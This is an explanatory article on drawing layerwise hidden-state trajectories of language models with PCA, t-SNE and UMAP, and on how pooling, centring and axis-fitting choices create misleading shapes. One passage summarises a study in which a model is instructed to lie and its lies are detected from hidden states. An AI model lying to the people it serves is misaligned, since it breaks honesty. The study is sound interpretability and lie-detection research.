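# Plotting Hidden States Across Layers with PCA and t-SNE: How the Plots Are Made and How They Mislead

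## What is a layerwise trajectory, and why do researchers draw one?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, revises those lists at each layer, and uses the final ones to predict the next word. A layerwise trajectory is the sequence of these numbers for one text, from before the first layer to after the last. Researchers often plot it as a two-dimensional path, using principal component analysis (PCA) or a method named t-SNE to reduce thousands of numbers to two. They then compare the paths of different sentences.

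### One sentence on its way through a model

A model that receives the sentence "The river froze." first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes four tokens, the three words and the full stop. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) learned in training. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in LLaMa-7B, one of the models that *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) examines. At this stage, "froze" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about a computer.

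The context comes in through the layers, of which this model has 32 (Ning and colleagues call them blocks). Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from the earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step throws the old vector away. Each computes a correction and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. If uₖ stands for everything that layer k adds, then

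hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + uₖ

where h₀ is the embedding. After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and converts it into a score for every possible next token.

Because the layers only add to the stream, all the hidden states have the same number of dimensions and belong to one shared space. This makes it reasonable to plot layer 3 and layer 30 on the same map. Each token has 33 vectors, counting the embedding, so the four tokens in our three-word sentence give 132 vectors, or about 540,000 numbers.

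To get a single path per sentence, the analyst boils the token vectors at each layer down to one, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, take the average, and define the trajectory of a prompt in a model with L layers as

τ = (h₀, h₁, …, h_L)

where each h is now the sentence's vector at that layer. The order matters. The same 33 vectors in a different order would be a different trajectory.

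Two other kinds of path look just like a layerwise trajectory when plotted. One follows the hidden state through a text, from one word or sentence to the next. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) collected roughly 9,800 trajectories of this kind, with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps, from reasoning that models had written out. The other follows the hidden state for a fixed input through training, across saved copies of the model (checkpoints). A bend in a layerwise path reflects something the layers did to a sentence. In a path through a text, a bend may only mean that the text changed subject, and in a path through training it reflects learning. The caption "hidden-state trajectory" could describe any of the three, so readers need to know what the steps are to interpret the shape.

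### Distance, direction and length

Researchers commonly use two measures to tell whether two sentences come closer together. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their vectors, calculated by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. A vector's length, also called its norm, is its distance from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero.

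Distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which of two vectors is closer to a third, even in two dimensions. Let a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), with lengths 5, 10 and 5. The distance from a to b is 5 and the distance from a to c is only about 1.4, so c is much closer to a by distance. But b is closer by cosine, because it points in exactly the same direction as a and their cosine is 1, while the cosine between a and c is 24/25, or 0.96.

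Distance and cosine similarity routinely disagree in this way in language models. Ning and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa the hidden states grow gradually longer from layer to layer, with a large jump in the last block. If every vector doubled in length without changing direction, every distance would double and every cosine similarity would stay the same. So the hidden states of two sentences can move farther apart while their cosine similarity stays the same or even increases. Any claim that representations converge should therefore specify the measure used.

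### What PCA and t-SNE try to keep

PCA keeps as much of the data's spread as possible. It finds the direction in which the chosen points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. A plot usually shows the first two. The result is something like a shadow cast from the angle that makes it widest. The method treats all points alike and does not bend the space, so straight lines stay straight. Ning and colleagues point out that it assumes the directions with the most variation are the meaningful ones, which may not hold, since a large difference can easily be an unimportant one. When they left the vectors at their natural lengths, the longer vectors of the later layers dominated the plot, so they rescaled all vectors to the same length before plotting.

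t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, tries to keep neighbourhoods. Points that are close together in the original space should be close together on the page. To achieve this the method moves the points about until the neighbour relations fit as well as they can in two dimensions, and it can stretch one region and squeeze another on the way. There is no single shadow and no fixed direction of view. What it gives up is mainly the large-scale layout: how far apart two distant groups lie, and on which side of each other. UMAP, a newer relative that appears in many of the same papers, has similar aims. Ning and colleagues preferred it to t-SNE because in their view it holds on to more of the large-scale arrangement.

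PCA and t-SNE both treat the hidden states as an unordered set of points. The analyst connects the points in layer order afterwards, so the straight lines between them are a drawing choice and not part of either method's output.

### What people hope to see

Researchers sometimes draw these plots hoping to see sentences group by meaning. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) is a typical example. It ran several language versions of the same data, including a set of school mathematics problems, through Qwen2-7B-Instruct and plotted the hidden states at each of the model's 28 layers with t-SNE. The points cluster by language near the input and output, but the languages mix in the middle layers. This mixing shows that a point's neighbours are no longer mostly in its own language. It may also mean that the model is working on meaning regardless of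 language, but the mixing alone doesn't establish this, because a question and its translation could still be at opposite ends of the cloud.

Others look for a separation between true and false factual statements. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both kinds and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. In their PCA plots, the points from the two conditions largely overlap in early layers, then split into a true cluster and a false one. In later layers, the arrow from one cluster's centre to the other's rotates in the lying condition until it points almost opposite to the arrow in the honest condition.

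Yang and colleagues also drew single trials as paths through the layers, using three directions they chose themselves instead of principal components. Three example paths (an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed attempt at one) start close together and begin to separate around layer 9. Some of this separation was expected, because the axes were built from the average differences between groups of these same kinds of trial. A test on statements that weren't used to choose the axes gives stronger evidence. From the projected paths alone, a simple classifier identified which of the three kinds a trial was 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the instructions were worded in unfamiliar ways, it was still right 77% of the time.

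Researchers' most ambitious hope is to see the paths settle. Pandey and colleagues plotted prompts about animals, which started out scattered and ended in a compact region. They describe the convergence they measured among related prompts as "consistent with attractor-like dynamics". An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a repeated process returns after a disturbance. A plot of undisturbed runs can show paths ending near each other, but not whether they would return after a disturbance.

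### Where the habit came from

The word "trajectory", and much of the approach that goes with it, comes from neuroscience. By the 2010s, laboratories could record from large numbers of neurons at once, and Cunningham and Yu (2014), in *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, asked what one can learn from a whole population that one could not learn from each neuron separately. One answer was to give every neuron its own axis, so that the firing rates at a given moment define a single point, which traces a trajectory over time. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, reviewed the research programme that grew from this idea, and Pandey and colleagues name it as their inspiration.

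PCA became the usual way to plot such paths. According to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity* (2022), it works well for neural activity because in many brain areas and tasks, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variation in firing. This does not establish that the same is true of a language model's hidden states. The practice also drew criticism within neuroscience. A much-cited paper by Churchland and colleagues had reported that activity in the motor cortex rotates through its state space during movement. In 2019, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* challenged that paper.

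A version of this plot for neural networks appeared even earlier. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a toy grammar. The network processed each sentence word by word, updating a single 70-dimensional hidden vector. Elman applied PCA and plotted what he called "trajectories through state space". One pair of sentences was "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their paths stay apart along the second principal component while the network must keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural, then converge after the main verb.

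*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a tool for recurrent networks, plots hidden states without projecting them. It draws each dimension of the hidden vector as its own line along the text and lets the user pick out the lines that rise and fall together.

All of these older paths run through time. Elman's network also applies the same weights at every word, so its path traces one repeated process. A layerwise path runs through depth instead, and each transformer layer has its own weights. Researchers adopted the vocabulary of motion (flow, settling, attractors) for layerwise paths fairly easily, but not all the conditions that gave it meaning hold there.

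### Two numbers in place of four thousand

One of Elman's plots shows the first and eleventh components, and he reminds the reader that these are only 2 of the 70 dimensions and that the network keeps nouns and verbs fully distinct along others. Likewise, the two "boys" sentences converge along one component. The difference in number has disappeared along that component, but the two states may still differ along others.

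With a modern model, the plot leaves out a much larger share of the data. One sentence's trajectory in a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions consists of 135,168 numbers, of which the plot shows 66. Points that are far apart can then look close together. If we draw only the first two coordinates of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50), they land on the same spot, though they are 50 units apart. A PCA plot leaves out 4,094 directions in which this could happen. PCA chooses the two directions that capture the most spread, but the rest may still add up to most of it. With t-SNE there is not even a fixed set of left-out directions, because the method sets the spacing on the page itself.

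People read distances and shapes on the page as if they were distances and shapes in the model. Two lines that run together look like two sentences becoming alike, a loop looks like a return to an earlier state, and a tight cluster at the end looks like a destination. To guard against this, Pandey and colleagues compute all their reported numbers from the original vectors and use projections only as illustration. Yang and colleagues also use the original vectors to measure how far the true–false direction turns, so the result cannot depend on the choice of projection.

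## How is a trajectory plot built, and which choices change it?

To draw a trajectory plot, an analyst picks some sentences, runs them through the model, saves the hidden states and pools them into one vector per sentence per layer. The analyst may then scale the vectors to equal length, subtract their average, or both. Next, the analyst chooses which vectors PCA uses to find its axes, projects all the vectors onto those axes and joins each sentence's points in layer order. Most of these choices can change the plot a good deal, and papers do not always report all of them.

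Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave 85 short statements to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 dimensions. A statement of n tokens produces 35 × n × 2,560 numbers, counting the embedding as well as the 34 layers. Pooling over the tokens removes the factor of n, so the whole set has 85 × 35 × 2,560 numbers. In general, N sentences, L layers and d dimensions give N × (L + 1) × d numbers. PCA needs a table with one row per point. The analyst can stack all the layers into one table of N(L + 1) rows, here 2,975, or make a separate table of N rows for each layer. The projection then multiplies each row by a d × 2 matrix, which gives two coordinates.

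### Which sentences, and which states

PCA finds the directions in which the chosen points vary most, so the choice of sentences shapes the axes. If ten sentences out of fifty are in French, the first axis may well separate French from English, even if the analyst was looking for something else. Lee's statements come from 17 contradictions and puzzles, each written in a standard form, three rewordings and a coherent control, so there are fewer independent cases than points. Yang and colleagues dropped the trials in which the model failed to follow its instructions before they measured the rotation of the true–false direction, so their results on lying cover only the trials in which the model lied as instructed.

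The analyst must also decide where in each layer to read the vectors. Ning and colleagues saved six per layer: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network (also called the MLP), and the residual stream after each of the two additions. Only the last two are states of the residual stream. The model's final normalisation makes the vectors much shorter. If the extraction code returns the last state after that step and all the others before it, the path ends in a large jump caused by the normalisation rather than by any layer.

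### From many tokens to one vector

Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. Attention brings in only earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this token's vector as containing a summary of the text. The method's weakness is that the result depends heavily on which token comes last.

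In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 450 test prompts with and without a final question mark. The cosine similarity they tracked fell from 1.0 to 0.6 through the layers when the question mark was present, but rose from 0.0 to 0.6 when it was absent. This is probably because every question mark has the same embedding, so prompts that end in one start out identical. An analyst could therefore report that the prompts diverge or that they converge, depending on whether they end in a question mark.

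Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens. Pandey and colleagues chose it because it depends less on position and works across prompts of different lengths. For prompts about a single word, however, they describe taking that word's own state, so one data set may mix two rules. Averaging also gives early tokens, whose states reflect little of the text, the same weight as late ones. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared averaging with using single tokens by testing whether captions are close together in Qwen3-14B when their images are close together in a vision model. For text that the model itself generated, the average did better than any single token. For prompt tokens, it did no better than the best individual tokens near the end. The prompt result is the relevant one for layerwise plots, which mostly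 use prompts.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the largest comparison of pooling rules, tests 19 rules on three models and 17 concepts, such as academic tone or hedging, mostly using passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The score is the probability that a simple classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, the best rule, a form of averaging, scored 0.7799 and the last token scored 0.7640. The gap grew to between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty, and the last token's score varied more from model to model. These results don't show which rule makes the better plot, because a classifier can find a concept in a pooled vector even if the distances between pooled vectors are misleading.

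Averaging distorts those distances in a predictable way. Suppose that each token's vector is the sum of a part c, common to all texts, and a part eᵢ of its own, and that these token-specific parts are independent, have typical length r and average out to zero. The mean over n tokens is

c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

The independent parts partly cancel, so their sum typically has a length of only √n · r, and the second term has a length of about r/√n. With 100 tokens, the token-specific part shrinks tenfold while c stays the same. Suppose c and the eᵢ all have length 10, in a space with many dimensions. Two single tokens from different texts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 and lie about 14 apart. For the means of two four-token sentences, the cosine is about 0.8 and the distance about 7. For the means of two 100-token texts, the cosine is about 0.99 and the distance about 1.4. The means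 of the long texts are almost identical, even though the tokens in one text share only c with the tokens in the other.

The effect is weaker for real tokens because they are not independent. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that averaging randomly chosen vectors reduces the expected mean distance within a set, and that the reduction grows with the number of vectors in each average. They then tried to separate the effect of length from that of content, using text-embedding models. Repeating a sentence ten times brought the embeddings of a set only slightly closer together. In a collection of scientific abstracts, joining ten unrelated sentences reduced the mean distance by roughly three times as much. A long text that stays on one subject therefore remains more distinct from other texts than the independent-token example suggests.

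Averaging also discards how the tokens spread around their mean. A text with token vectors (0, 2) and (4, 2) has the same average, (2, 2), as a text with (2, 0) and (2, 4). Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, devised a score for this loss, from 0 to 1, and applied it to 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The score averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.018 for GTE, a version of it fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. Most of the fine-tuned models they tested scored lower than their originals, though one scored higher. Trajectory plots usually show models without such fine-tuning, so the low scores may not apply to them.

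### Vector length and the origin

Lee's study has the clearest example of vector length dominating a plot. At layer 12, the first principal component showed almost nothing except how long each vector was. A statement's position on that component had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of its vector. The component held 92.2% of the variance, which would normally suggest a strong and simple structure, but its share fell to 26.1% when Lee rescaled every vector to length 1.

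Scaling to unit length removes this, and it also changes what distance means. For vectors of length 1,

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so the plot now shows differences in direction only. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether length matters to the question. An analyst who studies how strongly a model represents something may be throwing away the answer.

The most extreme lengths occur at the start of a text. Ning and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, the first token's hidden state becomes far longer than the others after the first few layers, and the excess shrinks again in the last ones. LLaMa puts a special marker at the start of every text, but the effect doesn't depend on that marker. When they fed in each item of the model's vocabulary alone, as the first token, the vast majority became very long too. Earlier research on such spikes suggests that they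 act partly as a bias term, a roughly constant quantity that the model can add to its calculations.

A first token with a very long vector can distort a mean considerably. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and all the others have length 50 (invented figures). The first token adds a vector of length 200 to the mean of a 5-token sentence, and one of length 67 to the mean of a 15-token sentence. If both sentences begin with the same start marker, its hidden state is the same in both, since nothing comes before it. The two means then differ by 133 in that direction only because one sentence is longer. This gap would come and go with depth as the spike does. Pandey and colleagues' prompts run from 5 to 15 tokens, and their formula averages over every token except padding. Ning and colleagues usually leave out the first position.

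Another remedy is to scale the token vectors to the same length before averaging them. The mean of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points in nearly the same direction as the longer vector. Scaling this mean afterwards doesn't change its direction. If we first scale both vectors to length 1, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which points halfway between them. The phrase "we normalised the vectors" could describe scaling before or after averaging.

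Centring means subtracting the average of all rows before looking for the axes. Standard PCA includes it, but Ning and colleagues leave it out to keep the position of the origin, and Hara and colleagues do the same in one of their figures. Suppose the data are two points, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Without centring, the first axis is horizontal because both points lie far out in that direction, and they land on the same spot along it. With centring, the first axis is vertical and they land on opposite sides. The uncentred axis accounts for 99% of the points' total squared length but none of the difference between them. A percentage from uncentred PCA is therefore not explained variance in the usual sense and is not comparable with percentages from centred PCA.

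### Which layers set the axes

The same hidden states can give three quite different plots, depending on which layers determine the axes. A joint fit puts the states from all layers in one table of N(L + 1) rows and computes a single pair of axes. A per-layer fit computes a new pair for each layer. A first-layer fit computes the axes from the first layer alone and then applies them to all the others.

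Lee fitted PCA separately to each layer for panels at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33. Each panel therefore shows the plane that captures the most variance in its own layer, which is reasonable for looking at one layer at a time, but the panels share no coordinates. PCA determines an axis only up to its sign, so a cloud can appear in mirror image in the next panel although nothing has moved. The axes can also swap. If the variance along two directions is 10 and 9 in one layer and 9.5 and 9.8 in the next, the second direction becomes the first axis, and a sentence that was on the far right now appears at the top. If the two variances are equal, any rotation of the two axes fits equally well. Lines joining points across these panels can therefore show large movements that did not happen in the hidden states.

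The problem is easy to miss when panels appear side by side. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, plotted the hidden states of Mistral-7B at layers 20, 25, 30 and the last, before and after training on translated questions. They observed that representations of different languages were farther apart after training. The main text doesn't specify whether the panels share a projection. If each panel has its own, the representations may have moved apart, or the new plane may only show more of an existing gap.

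Procrustes alignment can repair part of this. It takes two sets of matching points, such as the same N sentences at two layers, and fits one to the other as closely as possible. If A and B are the two centred N × 2 tables, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the sum of squared differences between AQ and B. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. This undoes flips, swaps and rotations of the axes, but it cannot recover anything that lies outside the two planes. If the planes differ, the aligned panels still show different parts of the space.

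Alignment can also erase a real result. In Yang and colleagues' study, the true–false direction under instructions to lie ends up almost opposite to the honest one. If an analyst plotted the two conditions separately and aligned the plots statement by statement, Procrustes would rotate one by nearly half a circle and hide the reversal. Yang and colleagues avoid this by projecting both conditions into a shared plane. Some versions of Procrustes also rescale one set of points to match the other, which would hide a real contraction of the cloud.

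Pandey and colleagues used a first-layer fit for their figures, although they call it global. They ran PCA on the layer-0 vectors of all prompts, kept 50 components and applied the same projection to every later layer, followed by a UMAP model also fitted at layer 0. This fixed coordinate system prevents flips and swaps, but it doesn't ensure that the paths reflect actual distances in the original space, although they believe it does. At layer 0 the model has not yet combined the words, and the plot omits whatever later layers add outside those 50 directions, which can make paths appear to converge when they don't. The UMAP step doesn't preserve distances either.

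### How depth can take up both axes

A joint fit has neither of these problems, since every layer has a say in the axes and all points share them. Its difficulty is that layers often differ from one another much more than sentences do. To see the consequences, split the vector of sentence i at layer k into four parts:

hᵢₖ = m + aₖ + bᵢ + cᵢₖ

Here m is the mean of all the vectors. The layer effect aₖ is the mean of layer k minus m, so it contains what all sentences have in common at that depth. The sentence effect bᵢ is the mean of sentence i over all layers, again minus m. The interaction cᵢₖ is what remains: how this sentence at this layer departs from what its layer and its identity would predict. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) divides hidden states within a layer in the same way, with token position in the place of depth. The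 squared lengths add up exactly:

total = N × Σ‖aₖ‖² + (L + 1) × Σ‖bᵢ‖² + Σ‖cᵢₖ‖²

where the total is the sum of squared distances from m. It is therefore possible to state what share of the variance belongs to each part.

Consider two sentences at three layers, in three dimensions.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | (0, 0, 1) | (10, 9, 1) | (20, 0, 4) |
| Sentence B | (0, 0, −1) | (10, 9, −1) | (20, 0, −4) |

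The total sum of squares is 544, of which the layer effect contributes 508, the sentence effect 24 and the interaction 12. PCA picks the first coordinate as its first axis and the second coordinate as its second, because the variance is largest there. Apart from a shift of the origin, the plot shows A and B following exactly the same path, from (0, 0) to (10, 9) to (20, 0), and it captures 93% of the variance. Yet the distance between the two sentences is 2, then 2, then 8, because they move apart in the one direction that the plot leaves out.

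Liu and colleagues' joint fit looks much like this on real data. They stacked the last-token states of all layers for a set of question prompts, centred the table and ran PCA on three Llama models. The points form smooth curves in order of depth, with each layer in its own zone, and they interpret this as the models' representations unfolding in a consistent way. They also report that vector length grows roughly exponentially with depth. Without rescaling, such growth would make the layer effect dominate almost any joint fit, and PCA tends to turn gradual change into smooth curves. The plot is therefore only weak evidence about how individual prompts move through the layers, though it is good evidence that the layers differ.

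The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' argument that the method is stable. The first-component curves for prompts with and without a question mark had a correlation above 0.98. If that component mostly tracks depth, nearly any two sets of prompts would produce highly correlated curves. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a different table for the same method, with one row per prompt and all its layers side by side. PCA on that table gives one point per prompt, not a path across layers.

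A simple way to see the sentences is to subtract each layer's own mean before the joint fit. This removes m and aₖ and keeps a single set of axes for all layers. In the example, A's coordinates become 1, 1 and 4 and B's become −1, −1 and −4, so the plot shows them separating. However, it no longer shows the whole trajectory, because any movement the sentences share is gone. Authors could also report the shares directly. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does something similar for another split, reporting the fraction of hidden-state variance that the task and the current token don't explain.

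### What preprocessing changed in GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning and colleagues' study illustrates many of these choices on the same data. They used passages from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa-7B. They call the GPT-2 model Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the 12-layer small model. For LLaMa, they first used PCA to reduce the vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions to save memory, but they measured vector lengths on the original vectors.

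For their layerwise plots, the researchers scaled each vector to unit length and left out the first token. They computed the axes from all the individual states but plotted only averages. Averaging over passages leaves the differences between layers and between positions in the text. In GPT-2 this produces a row of wavy lines, one per layer, because the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. LLaMa handles position inside its attention step, and its pattern is less clear. Averaging over positions instead leaves the differences between layers and between passages. Both versions show an orderly progression from layer to layer. Because averaging removes most of the other variation, the plots can't show how much the individual states of neighbouring layers overlap.

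To study position on its own, they averaged over passages and layers, kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2's pattern, a kind of high-dimensional helix, is visible in every pair. LLaMa's pattern, a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, is clear in the first few components but disappears in the later ones. A plot of only the first two components would have made the two patterns seem equally robust. Rescaling mattered little here, leaving the GPT-2 plots nearly identical and making the LLaMa plots slightly clearer.

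The main finding is that in the middle blocks (2 to 8 in GPT-2, 6 to 27 in LLaMa), attention outputs occupy a different region from MLP outputs, before the model adds either to the residual stream. The separation appears in PCA plots of passage averages, with vectors at their natural length or scaled to unit length, and in UMAP plots of individual outputs, so it is less likely to be a product of any one of these choices. Hidden states need not fall into two groups as well, because each already contains the contributions of both components from all earlier layers.

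In some UMAP runs on LLaMa, a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area. Many plots had no outliers when the researchers fitted UMAP on 100,000 states, but almost none were free of them at 500,000, and a full day of adjusting settings didn't fix this. Long vectors could not be the cause because the researchers had used cosine distance, and they also ruled out near-zero vectors. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 states, at a full stop in a recipe. Another had 137, nearly all at a vertical-bar character. The states at the full stop and one of the vertical bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions, yet UMAP placed them practically on top of each other.

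## What shapes does PCA give to a path through many dimensions?

When PCA reduces a path through thousands of dimensions to two, its mathematics often produces a smooth arch. A sentence's path through a model's layers can look like this, but so can a path whose steps each go in a new, unrelated direction. An arch is therefore weak evidence about what the layers are doing.

### How PCA finds its axes

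Suppose we have n points with d coordinates each. We put them in a table X with one row per point. Centring turns X into X̂, and the covariance matrix is

C = X̂ᵀX̂ / n

This is a d × d table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and every other entry measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together. Along any direction v of length 1, the points have variance vᵀCv. PCA looks for the direction that makes this number largest, which is always an eigenvector of C, meaning a direction that C stretches or shrinks but does not turn:

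Cv = λv

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the one with the next largest is the second, and so on. The explained variance of component k is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

For example, the points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) have their average at the origin. Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, and the off-diagonal entry of C is 2. The variance is 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so the first component explains 90% of the total variance.

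For a path there is a more convenient route to the same answer. The n × n table

G = X̂X̂ᵀ

contains the dot product of every pair of centred points. Its non-zero eigenvalues g₁, g₂, … are n times those of C, so the shares are the same. If uₖ is the eigenvector of G (with length 1) that belongs to gₖ, then the coordinates of the n points along component k are √gₖ · uₖ. For 33 layers of a 4,096-dimensional model, G has only 33 rows and columns, and each uₖ has one entry per layer. In other words, uₖ is the curve we would see if we plotted component k against depth.

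The entries of G depend only on the distances between the points. Two paths with the same pairwise distances therefore give the same PCA plot, apart from flips, even if they run through completely different dimensions.

### A path with no preferred direction

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

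xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The result holds for any independent steps that have a mean of zero and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

In that case chance hardly matters, because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/64. We can treat the steps as orthogonal and give each a length of 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points on the path is the number of steps between them. These distances determine the PCA plot, so we can work it out in advance.

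Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had already found the eigenvalues for a path of any length. For orthogonal steps of length 1, G has the same eigenvectors as a much simpler matrix L, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the reciprocals of L's. L compares each entry of a list u with its two neighbours:

(Lu)ₜ = 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁

At the two ends, where there is only one neighbour, it takes the difference from that neighbour. Now let u be a cosine wave, uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for points t = 1 to n. The rule for adding cosines gives

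2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁ = (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)) · uₜ

so the wave keeps its shape and is an eigenvector. The offset of ½ makes the formula work at the ends as well. Since 2 − 2 cos(πk/n) equals 4 sin²(πk/2n), the eigenvalues of G are

gₖ = 1 / (4 sin²(πk/2n)),  k = 1, 2, …, n − 1

and they add up to (n² − 1)/6. The slowest wave has the smallest eigenvalue in L and so the largest in G. It becomes the first principal component, and the components after it are faster and faster waves.

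For a long path, sin x is close to x for the first few components, so gₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the total, about n²/6, gives the share of component k:

6 / (π²k²)

For a walk in infinitely many dimensions with no favoured direction, the first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. Both papers round the sum, 76%, up to about 80%. Twelve components are enough for 95%.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted curves for the first five components mostly differed from the actual ones by less than the width of the plotted line. When they used only 1,000 dimensions and made the steps larger in some directions than in others, the curves became noisier but kept their shape.

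### The case of 33 points

A path through a 32-layer model has 33 points. If each of the 32 updates has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the path takes one step of equal length in each of 32 dimensions. The kth eigenvalue is then 1/(4 sin²(πk/66)), and the eigenvalues sum to (33² − 1)/6, or about 181.3. The first three are 110.4, 27.7 and 12.3, or 60.9%, 15.3% and 6.8% of the total.

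These shares are large because PCA is run on positions, and each position includes every step before it. The step into layer 16 separates the first 16 positions from the last 17, so it contributes 16 × 17/33, or about 8.2, to the total sum of squares. The first step separates only one position from the rest and contributes 32/33. The steps into layers 16 and 17 also divide the positions in almost the same way, so a single direction that combines them captures most of what both contribute. If we ran PCA on the 32 steps instead of the 33 positions, every direction would have a share of about 3%.

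High explained variance is therefore not evidence of low-dimensional computation. Two components would capture 76% of the variance in a layerwise path even if its 32 updates were unrelated.

The coordinates of selected layers show the shape of the path. The signs are arbitrary, as always in PCA.

| Layer | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
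| 8 | 1.79 | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| 16 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 24 | −1.79 | −0.06 | 0.65 |
| 32 | −2.58 | 1.29 | −0.86 |

The path moves steadily from one side to the other along the first component. Along the second, it falls until layer 16, then rises back to exactly its starting value.

### Why the curve turns halfway

The turn follows from a school formula. The first component is a cosine, cos θ, where θ runs from almost 0 to almost π along the path. The second is cos 2θ. If we write x for the first and y for the second, leaving out their different amplitudes, then

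y = cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1 = 2x² − 1

which is a parabola. Its lowest point is at x = 0, where θ = π/2, halfway along the path. (Since the sign is arbitrary, it may appear as a highest point.) The third component against the first gives 4x³ − 3x, an S-shaped curve. Curves that plot one wave against another in this way are known as Lissajous curves, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that every pair of components of such a walk gives one.

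The bend also has a geometric cause. The two ends of the 33-point path are √32, or about 5.7, apart. If the path were straight, layer 16 would be about 2.8 from each end. It is √16, or 4, from each, so it lies well off the line between them. Every path with orthogonal steps bulges this way, and the second component points largely in the direction of the bulge.

Other pairs of components can also mislead, by making distant layers appear to coincide. In a plot of the third component against the second, the 33-point path crosses itself, with layers 5 and 27 at exactly the same spot, as if the model had returned to an earlier state. In the full space, the two layers are 22 steps and a distance of about 4.7 apart, and the path never revisits a point.

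The plot also distorts the size of the updates. All of them have length 1, but in the plane of the first two components the first and last appear to be only about 0.05 long, and the middle one about 0.25. Cosine waves are flat at their ends, so the path seems to start slowly, speed up and then nearly stop. A reader could conclude that the representation settles in the last layers, even though the last update is as large as any other.

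### Influenza in two dimensions

Moore and Ahmed came to this problem through the influenza virus H3N2, which changes gradually, so antibodies against older strains become less effective against newer ones. Researchers picture the strains as points in an "antigenic space", where the distance between a strain and a blood serum reflects how poorly the serum's antibodies work against that strain. Earlier studies had mapped this space accurately in only two dimensions and found no improvement beyond five. These results might suggest that the virus evolves in a space of few dimensions.

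To test this, Moore and Ahmed generated artificial strains from a random walk in 100 dimensions. They mapped the strains with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances between them match the measured ones. In its classical form, this method is equivalent to PCA. They fitted maps with 2 to 20 dimensions to 90% of the distances and used them to predict the other 10%. Maps with more than two dimensions did not predict these distances any better, although the random walk had 100 dimensions.

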